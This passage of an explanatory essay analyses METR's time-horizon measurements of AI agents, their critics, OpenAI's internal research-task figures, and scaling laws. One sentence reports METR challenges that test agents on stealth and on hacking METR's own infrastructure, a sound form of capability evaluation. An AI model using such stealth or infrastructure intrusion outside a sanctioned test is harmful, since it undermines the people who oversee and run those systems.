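The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours. That makes the 80% horizon about 24 minutes. The 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, which helps explain why METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

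If two models have the same slope, their 80% horizons are the same fraction of their 50% horizons, so both measures double at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends for the two. A flatter slope widens the gap between the horizons. If the slope were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 11 minutes.

At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, it tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If every run were independent, a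 model's repeated attempts at a task should all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. So the horizon mostly describes which tasks a model can do, and running it again on a task it has failed will often not help.

METR estimates each model's horizon separately, without using its release date, and then plots the horizons against release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential curve. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

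### Results from 2025 to November 2026

When METR published the chart in March 2025, showing a doubling time of seven months, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a task length of a little under an hour. METR suggested that task length matters so much because models seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any one of them. METR also said then that the pace might have picked up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this.

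In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also re-estimated the horizons of older models. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
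| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate in the table lies within the old interval, but the estimate for the oldest model fell and those for the newer ones rose. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the enlarged set. The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was testing largely the same models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A reasonable decision about which tasks to include shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, so when someone reports that the trend has sped up or slowed down by a similar amount, the choice of tasks may be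 the reason.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The model succeeded at most of METR's tasks, but estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. With so few long tasks, the results on a handful can move the estimate by many hours.

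By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considered measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tried to establish a quick upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 by testing it on only 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could conclude only that the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend. For about half a year, then, the chart showed very little about whether growth at the frontier was still exponential, because METR would have run out of hard enough tasks for both a model exactly on trend and one far above it.

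METR restored some of that range in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks, in the update that reported the 3.6-month doubling time. Faisal, citing The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that finish a working week's task. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, as Newsroom America notes. In METR's earlier sets, such estimates came from experts' judgement or from test runs staff did to check that a task worked. Timing people properly on tasks this long is very expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, about a month for one person, and some attempts will fail and not count towards the average.

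Estimated times would have to be badly wrong to create the trend on their own. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles ten times in three years. If METR's experts overestimated all the longest tasks by a factor of two, the latest horizons would really be half as long, which leaves nine doublings in three years, or one every four months. A bias that kept growing with task length would distort the trend more, because each extension of the task set would add some false growth.

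### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

An error that affects every model equally changes all the horizons by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. This is the main reason to trust the doubling time more than any single horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym in November 2026, supports this. METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who give up would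 mostly have needed longer than those who finish. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would if the people who did the easy ones had done them, and the real growth is faster than the chart suggests.

Other problems affect only one part of the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the results of 26 AI models. They found it close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where tasks hardly got more difficult for the models as they got longer. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five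 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the chart. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of those estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

Lewis suspects a related fault in the way METR assembled its tasks. About a quarter of them, the easiest, come from a collection of single, short software actions, and most of the rest come from a collection of longer jobs that require many actions in sequence. Small improvements in each action add up over a long sequence: a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that does so 99.5% of the time has the same chance of completing 138. The longer jobs may therefore magnify small differences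 between models. If so, steady progress would seem to speed up as models finished the easy collection and moved on to the harder one, which could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024.

He also shows that joining the two collections can have perverse results. If the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

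Both criticisms weaken the evidence for a change of pace in 2024, when the leading models were in this part of the scale. They explain much less of what happened afterwards. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 3.6 doublings in a year, all above the flat stretch. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon still doubled about every five months.

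### What METR says a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work on its own for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

METR compares AI with people who are new to the job. Its contractors had never seen the tasks before, whereas most professionals know their employer's code, their colleagues and the history of a project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much faster, so an eight-hour horizon may represent much less than a day of that employee's work.

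A long task in METR's sense is a single, connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people or many copies of a model. The typical long task is more like finding faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with precise instructions and results that a program can mark. Its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of marking it automatically. Naam's main criticism is that the need for automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks. He calculates that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for work inside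 the company, which would be about 12 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's conversion from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, and it falls in a range where METR had already stopped trusting its tasks. The conversion may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because METR's own experiments also show large drops on less tidy work.

Task length is not always a useful measure of difficulty. On METR's software tasks, the time people need is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak connection between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers had a similar result for a broad range of economically valuable work. One can still calculate a horizon in such fields, but can infer little from a longer horizon about which tasks the model can now do.

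### Why steady improvement could appear as doubling

Lewis argues that even if the doubling is real and every task was timed perfectly, it may reflect how much longer humans take on harder tasks rather than how fast AI is improving.

Lewis starts with a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. This score rose along a straight line until about 2024 and has followed a steeper one since. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes and Opus 4.5 had 293 (METR had corrected a fitting error since its January estimate). By Lewis's rule of thumb, this seven-hour increase corresponds to about eight more tasks completed in every hundred.

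Some of this follows from METR's formula, an item response model that treats the logarithm of the horizon as the AI's ability. When every AI takes the same test, this kind of formula almost always gives an ability that closely tracks the total score. Whether steady gains in score produce doublings also depends on how long people took to do the tasks, which METR measured or estimated separately. If each step up in difficulty had added ten minutes to the human time instead of multiplying it, steady gains in score would have lengthened the horizon by a constant amount.

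Lewis's explanation is that human completion times rise steeply as tasks get harder for the person doing them. He could answer a times-table question much faster than a child who has to work it out. A question from a doctoral maths qualifying exam would take him weeks of study, but a doctoral student would need far less time. Yet few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths than him.

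One can write the idea as an equation. Let *D* be a task's difficulty and *H* the ability of the people METR timed, with units chosen so that one more unit of difficulty doubles the time:

log₂ t = D − H.

A model of ability *C* has an even chance on tasks whose difficulty equals *C*. Those tasks take people 2^(C − H) hours, so the model's time horizon is

h = 2^(C − H).

If *C* rises by the same amount every four months, *h* doubles every four months, so linear growth in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon. If METR had hired people twice as fast, *H* would be one unit higher and every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

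Decent evidence supports the first equation. Psychologists who study response times on tests generally find that they vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and a common model of test-taking has almost exactly this form. Nguyen and Fithian's result also fits, since outside the flat stretch each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by about the same amount. But their difficulty scale assumes a logistic curve, so it cannot prove that the steps are equal. Lewis also cites METR's finding that its own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as outside contractors. This is weaker support because familiarity may explain most of the difference. The tasks came from maintaining METR's own code, which its engineers already knew.

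Lewis argues that treating hours as units of capability leads to absurd comparisons. Opus 4.6, a minor version released less than three months after Opus 4.5, added 426 minutes to the time horizon, while all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 had added 293. He concedes that this example may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its confidence interval was very wide, and at an 80% success rate the step was only 40% as large as everything before it. But he notes that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds everything before it, at both success rates, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

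Any quantity that doubles behaves like this, since each doubling adds as much as the total before it. A bank balance growing at a fixed rate gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier growth, and nobody finds that absurd. The examples seem absurd only because they treat hours as amounts of ability. They are a good reason not to say that Opus 4.6 is two and a half times as capable as Opus 4.5, but they don't count against saying that it can finish tasks two and a half times as long.

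### Time as the cost of work

Lewis raises the best reply to his own argument, which is that time is the "real currency" of capabilities for people and AI alike. Employers pay for hours rather than difficulty. At $100 an hour, paying a person to do the longest task that Opus 4.5 could finish with a 50% success rate would have cost about $490. The longest such task for Opus 4.6 would have cost about $1,200. If the length of these tasks grows exponentially, so does the cost of hiring a person to do them, even if the models' ability rises by the same small step each time.

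The time horizon matters, but doubling it doesn't necessarily double the economic value of AI. Suppose a company spends the same total number of hours on tasks of one to two hours, tasks of two to four hours, tasks of four to eight hours, and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then brings one more of these bands within AI's reach, so the amount of work AI can do grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially. It would grow as fast as the horizon only if each band contained twice as many hours as the one before, which would put most of the company's work in its longest tasks.

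Lewis adds that anyone who measures AI in hours must measure people the same way. On that scale, many orders of magnitude would separate a five-year-old from someone with a doctorate in mathematics, and there would probably be many more above that. A model could surpass the average expert a hundredfold or a thousandfold and still be far from superhuman. To show how far the scale might extend, he asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

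## Progress on one measure and progress of the whole model

People often treat a chart of time horizons as a chart of AI as a whole. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth. To show how fast AI is improving, the paper takes Kwa and colleagues' data on the tasks that models complete 80% of the time and extends the seven-month doubling to 2030. It concludes that AI becomes more than three times as capable every year and that by 2030 it would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

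The arithmetic is right, since growing 5,000-fold takes 12.3 doublings, and at seven months each, these would run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030. But Kwa and colleagues measured the length of tasks, while O'Neill and colleagues call this "task difficulty", then model capability, and finally write about how capable "AI systems" are.

### The inference in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

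1. The length of the software tasks that the best models finish 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months.
2. It will keep doubling at that pace until 2030.
3. A model that finishes software tasks *n* times as long is *n* times as good at software.
4. A model that is *n* times as good at software is *n* times as capable overall.
5. Therefore models in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4.

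METR's data support the seven-month doubling. Nobody can know that it will last until 2030, but the forecast may be too cautious, since METR's more recent doubling times are shorter. The mistake is to treat growth in the length of tasks as equal growth in ability. If Lewis is right that human working time rises steeply with difficulty, 12 doublings increase the hours 5,000-fold but raise the difficulty by only 12 equal steps.

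Even if METR had found a perfect unit of programming skill, progress in programming would not show how much a model had improved at everything else. A model could become 5,000 times as good at programming without getting any better at running a meeting or judging a legal argument. Applying that figure to the whole model would require showing that its other abilities had grown by the same factor.

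The paper by O'Neill and colleagues also cites a framework that scores models across ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4 by this framework, but about 25 times as capable by the extrapolated chart (5,000 divided by 200). No model could be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 on the framework, because a perfect score is only 3.7 times GPT-4's. A percentage score is a poor unit of capability too, so the true ratio isn't 2 either. The factor depends on which measure one picks.

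O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Their main worry is that society will underestimate how disruptive AI is. That worry depends only on models in 2030 being considerably better at many things that matter, which is a much weaker conclusion than the number.

### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

AI researchers have made a similar inference before. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thinks some early optimism came from the idea that solving chess would be roughly equivalent to solving AI. He quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote in 1983 that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The scientists thought they could isolate these principles in chess as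 easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967.

It was a reasonable guess, because playing chess well seems to take planning, memory and insight into an opponent's intentions. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out, with hindsight, that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

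IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so it didn't need whatever general abilities let people play well while examining far fewer. Chess engines kept improving until one running on a phone could beat any human player, but they could still only play chess.

Chess strength, unlike intelligence, can be measured on a ratio scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an engine that gains 40 Elo points a year doubles its odds of winning against a fixed opponent every three years. After 30 years its odds are a thousand times as high, so it is reasonable to call it a thousand times as strong. This is exponential growth in a single measured capability, but it doesn't show whether the engine can read a sentence, because a measure can have a proper unit without being representative of a system's other capabilities.

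The chess researchers were partly right. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one learning method, although its skill at one game didn't carry over to the others and DeepMind had to train it separately for each. Today's language models are also much less specialised than any chess engine, since the same model can write code, translate a letter and explain a blood test. Chess shows that one ability can improve much faster than the rest, but we need evidence to know how far this happens in language models.

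### Why some abilities grow faster than others

Models improve faster at some tasks than others partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the successful ones. This works best when a computer can recognise success, for example by running tests on a program or checking the answer to a sum. A developer can then mark a million attempts overnight. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is hard to recognise. It may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

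Benchmark designers also want tasks that a computer can mark, because marking by hand is slow and expensive. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that METR's tasks have this property, as do those of most AI benchmarks. So researchers largely measure progress on the kind of task where training produces the most progress. A real rise in a benchmark score can still overstate how much the model has improved at other tasks.

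Benchmark designers also have to choose tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. A test that every model passes, such as multiplying long numbers, can't distinguish between them, and neither can a test that every model fails. Suppose models have mastered 30 of 100 skills, fail badly at 60 and are improving quickly at 10. A benchmark built from those ten might rise from 20% to 80% in a year, while the average across all 100 skills rises by 6 points. The next year, the designers replace those ten skills with ten that have just started to improve, and the new benchmark rises just as steeply.

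A model's abilities can therefore be very uneven. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI in which AI agents (models that can take actions as well as produce text) recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this even for programs that would take people weeks to recreate. They did much worse at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. The report drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and METR's work with AI companies. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

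A person who has one of these abilities usually has the others. Someone who can rebuild a complex program from its behaviour alone has probably spent years learning to plan and to notice when an approach is failing, so an employer can infer a lot from one impressive result. The same inference is much riskier with a model, which may have acquired the skill in another way.

### What one score can tell us about the rest

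Still, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The ECI equation, which gives each AI model a single number for its capability, accounted for 86% of the variation in Ho and colleagues' scores. If AI abilities were as unrelated as playing chess and translating French, one number per model would fit the scores very poorly. The 86% somewhat overstates how much that number explains, because some of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

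The same equation assumes a single underlying ability, but a given rise in ECI still predicts different gains on different tests. Suppose a model scores 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and its successor is 10 ECI points better. Using the slopes that Epoch AI gives, the successor's expected score is 89% on ARC-AGI but only 69% on WeirdML.

Some evidence also suggests that general training helps with tasks far from any benchmark. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes how Anthropic tested whether its models could get a four-legged robot to carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish the set. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished all but one on its own in under ten minutes. Import AI attributes the improvement to scaling up a general-purpose model. However,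 getting a robot to act involves a lot of programming, so the improvement may partly come from the models' already familiar progress in software.

Nearly every benchmark score has also risen over time, so any two rising scores will correlate even if neither ability affects the other, as children's height and vocabulary do. Comparing models released in the same months would better test whether they have a general ability.

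Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so a much higher score on one is good evidence that a model is better at most of what benchmarks cover. It is weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks rarely test, and it doesn't show how many times better the whole model is.

### Research work inside OpenAI

Companies that use AI for their own research can see how well it does on work that wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has some of the most detailed figures. The percentages below are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed a research task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

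| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. This is rapid progress on real work. But it isn't evidence of exponential growth, because measurements from two dates aren't enough to show the shape of a curve, and a rate of 46% can double only once more without exceeding 100%.

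OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in the models' ability. The table understates the improvement if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents tend to botch.

The average success rate also describes very few of the jobs well, even within one company's technical work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Both jobs belong to software and machine learning, the field in which METR measures time horizons, so performance varies widely within that field as well as between fields as different as coding and diplomacy.

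Other measures from the same company changed at different rates. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400. OpenAI says that a shift to more expensive models may explain some of the increase. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. That is strong evidence that the agents are useful, but it would be hard to calculate from it how many times as capable they are as last year's.

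Much of the work still depends on people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier set of OpenAI's figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers rarely delegated high-level planning. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that published those figures, OpenAI writes that the overall pace of research "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because research has many potential bottlenecks.

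A bottleneck can limit how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing and running code and the other half choosing questions and judging results. If an agent did the coding 5,000 times as fast and nothing else changed, the week's work would still take about half a week, so the whole job would be only about twice as fast.

METR tried to measure the effect on a whole piece of work directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training a finished model) run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This ratio is easy to interpret because it compares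 hours of human work on the same task. But it comes from a small pilot with only one task, whose result a computer can easily check. A task that depended more on taste or planning might give a very different ratio.

### METR's tests of judgment

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks with no simple way to check the answer. They chose ones that matter for automating AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything.

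The models had to design new tests for AI models and score philosophical arguments. METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, and Newsroom America reports that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. METR had already been moving toward tasks like these. In September, METR (2026) described its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR still added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project and a set of problems in conceptual argument.

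The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is evidence that models have made some headway on judgment. But the grades rank models without measuring the distance between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

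Researchers find exponential growth where they can measure progress precisely, but those are mainly the areas where training works best. In other areas, progress might be slower, or it might be nearly as fast but harder to see. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that fully understanding their abilities will take much more work.

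### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam argues that the gap already appears in real work and is growing. He got his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by converting the ECI scores of the models each company was using into METR-style time horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario has worse ratios, 111 and 114. Naam thinks the forecasters did their best before companies published data on real work, and that many of their predictions were remarkably accurate.

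The growth of OpenAI's internal horizon looks much slower at some success rates than at others, as the company's figures for March and October show. One can draw a curve like METR's through each month's two task lengths, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges).

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
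| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The 80% horizon barely moved because the agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are very rough, since they lie far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. Still, the 80% figures are close to Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes. His case is therefore strongest as a claim about reliability. Agents sometimes finish much longer tasks than they used to, but the length of task they finish 80% of the time may have grown much less.

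One of several objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert into time horizons. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and at Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, the conversion would have to be off by 25 points to explain the gap. That is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compared each company's internal results with the horizons predicted for its own models. It matters more for his larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies with the best models of September 2026, whoever made them.

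Anthropic might still get much more out of AI in its own research, but the public evidence can't settle whether it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Even the full data might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

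The last objection is that some tasks in real work are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so few of those can be impossible. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example of a two-hour horizon, this would make the 80% horizon about 2.2 times shorter. If one in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length above zero.

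Impossible tasks could therefore explain a little of the gap or nearly all of it, depending on how common they are. They explain slow growth less easily, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizons of old and new models by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. To slow growth, the share would have to rise, for instance because researchers had started to hand over vaguer and more ambitious requests.

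## Arguments that intelligence must grow exponentially or faster

Measurements don't establish how fast whole models are improving, but some people think exponential growth follows from how AI is built. Some point to the falling price of computing. Others argue that designing AI takes intelligence, so better AI should speed up its own improvement.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument from computing power that AI must grow exponentially. He argued that technology gets faster and cheaper exponentially because engineers use today's technology to build tomorrow's, and that computing is the clearest case.

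1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. This growth will last for decades.
3. Machine intelligence rises in proportion to computing power.
4. Therefore machine intelligence grows exponentially.

The record supports the claim about computing prices. Kurzweil traced them back to about 1900, through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the growth rate was rising, but Genewein and colleagues describe growth of about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which is exponential but not accelerating in rate.

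AI of a given ability is getting cheaper much faster than computing is. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score through AI companies' paid services has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the average at 13-fold. They calculate that if the price fell by a more cautious fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. More people could then afford today's AI, but the fall in price doesn't show how much more able the best AI will be.

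Every technology eventually reaches a limit. Engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, for example. Kurzweil agreed, but argued that the growth would last because a new technology had taken over whenever an old one reached its limit. His history contains four such transitions, which is weak evidence that a fifth will happen in time to keep the growth going.

Cheaper chips also account for only part of the recent growth in compute. Developers' spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold each year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply spending about 9,500-fold, more than the world economy could pay for. So the compute used for the largest training runs can't keep growing fourfold each year for decades, even if chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

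The claim that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power is the weakest part of the argument. Kurzweil linked the two by estimating how much computing a human brain does. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 20 million billion calculations per second. Critics replied that a computer this fast is useless without the right software. Kurzweil expected researchers to get that software by scanning brains and copying how they work.

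Language models changed this dispute because developers can now get better software by using more compute in training, without copying a brain. Researchers could therefore measure how much a given amount of compute improves the software.

### How much a million times more compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen. The error followed a simple formula:

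L = (C₀ / C)^0.05.

*L* is the average prediction error, *C* is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant. The formula applies when developers split the compute optimally between a larger model and longer training. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the error by only 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

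If halving the error counts as doubling intelligence, intelligence is far from proportional to compute, but it would still grow exponentially. Suppose effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows tenfold a year. The inverse of the error then grows by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 12% a year, and doubles every six years. Kurzweil's conclusion would still hold, but the growth would be too slow to call an explosion.

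Even this slow exponential has to end, because the error can't fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curves to flatten eventually. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated where the floor lies, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the floor, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

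Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow about equally. To show this, they trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and did better on most tests.

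If developers follow this advice, the part of the error above the floor shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute. A 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues changed the constants, lowering this factor to about 50. The earlier figure of a million refers to halving the whole error. If there is a floor, a model already close to it can never halve its whole error, however much compute its developers use.

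The same growth in compute therefore produces very different growth in "intelligence", depending on how one converts error into ability. In every row below, effective compute is assumed to grow tenfold a year.

| What counts as ability | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute itself (Kurzweil's proportion) | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Inverse of the error above the floor (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1.42-fold | 2 years |
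| Inverse of the whole error, with no floor (Kaplan and colleagues) | 1.12-fold | 6 years |

Neither formula covers everything developers now do. Since 2024 they have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models work on a problem for longer before answering. These methods make a model more capable, but not necessarily better at predicting ordinary text. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted the benefits of compute very well over limited ranges, but also cite cases where simple laws fail.

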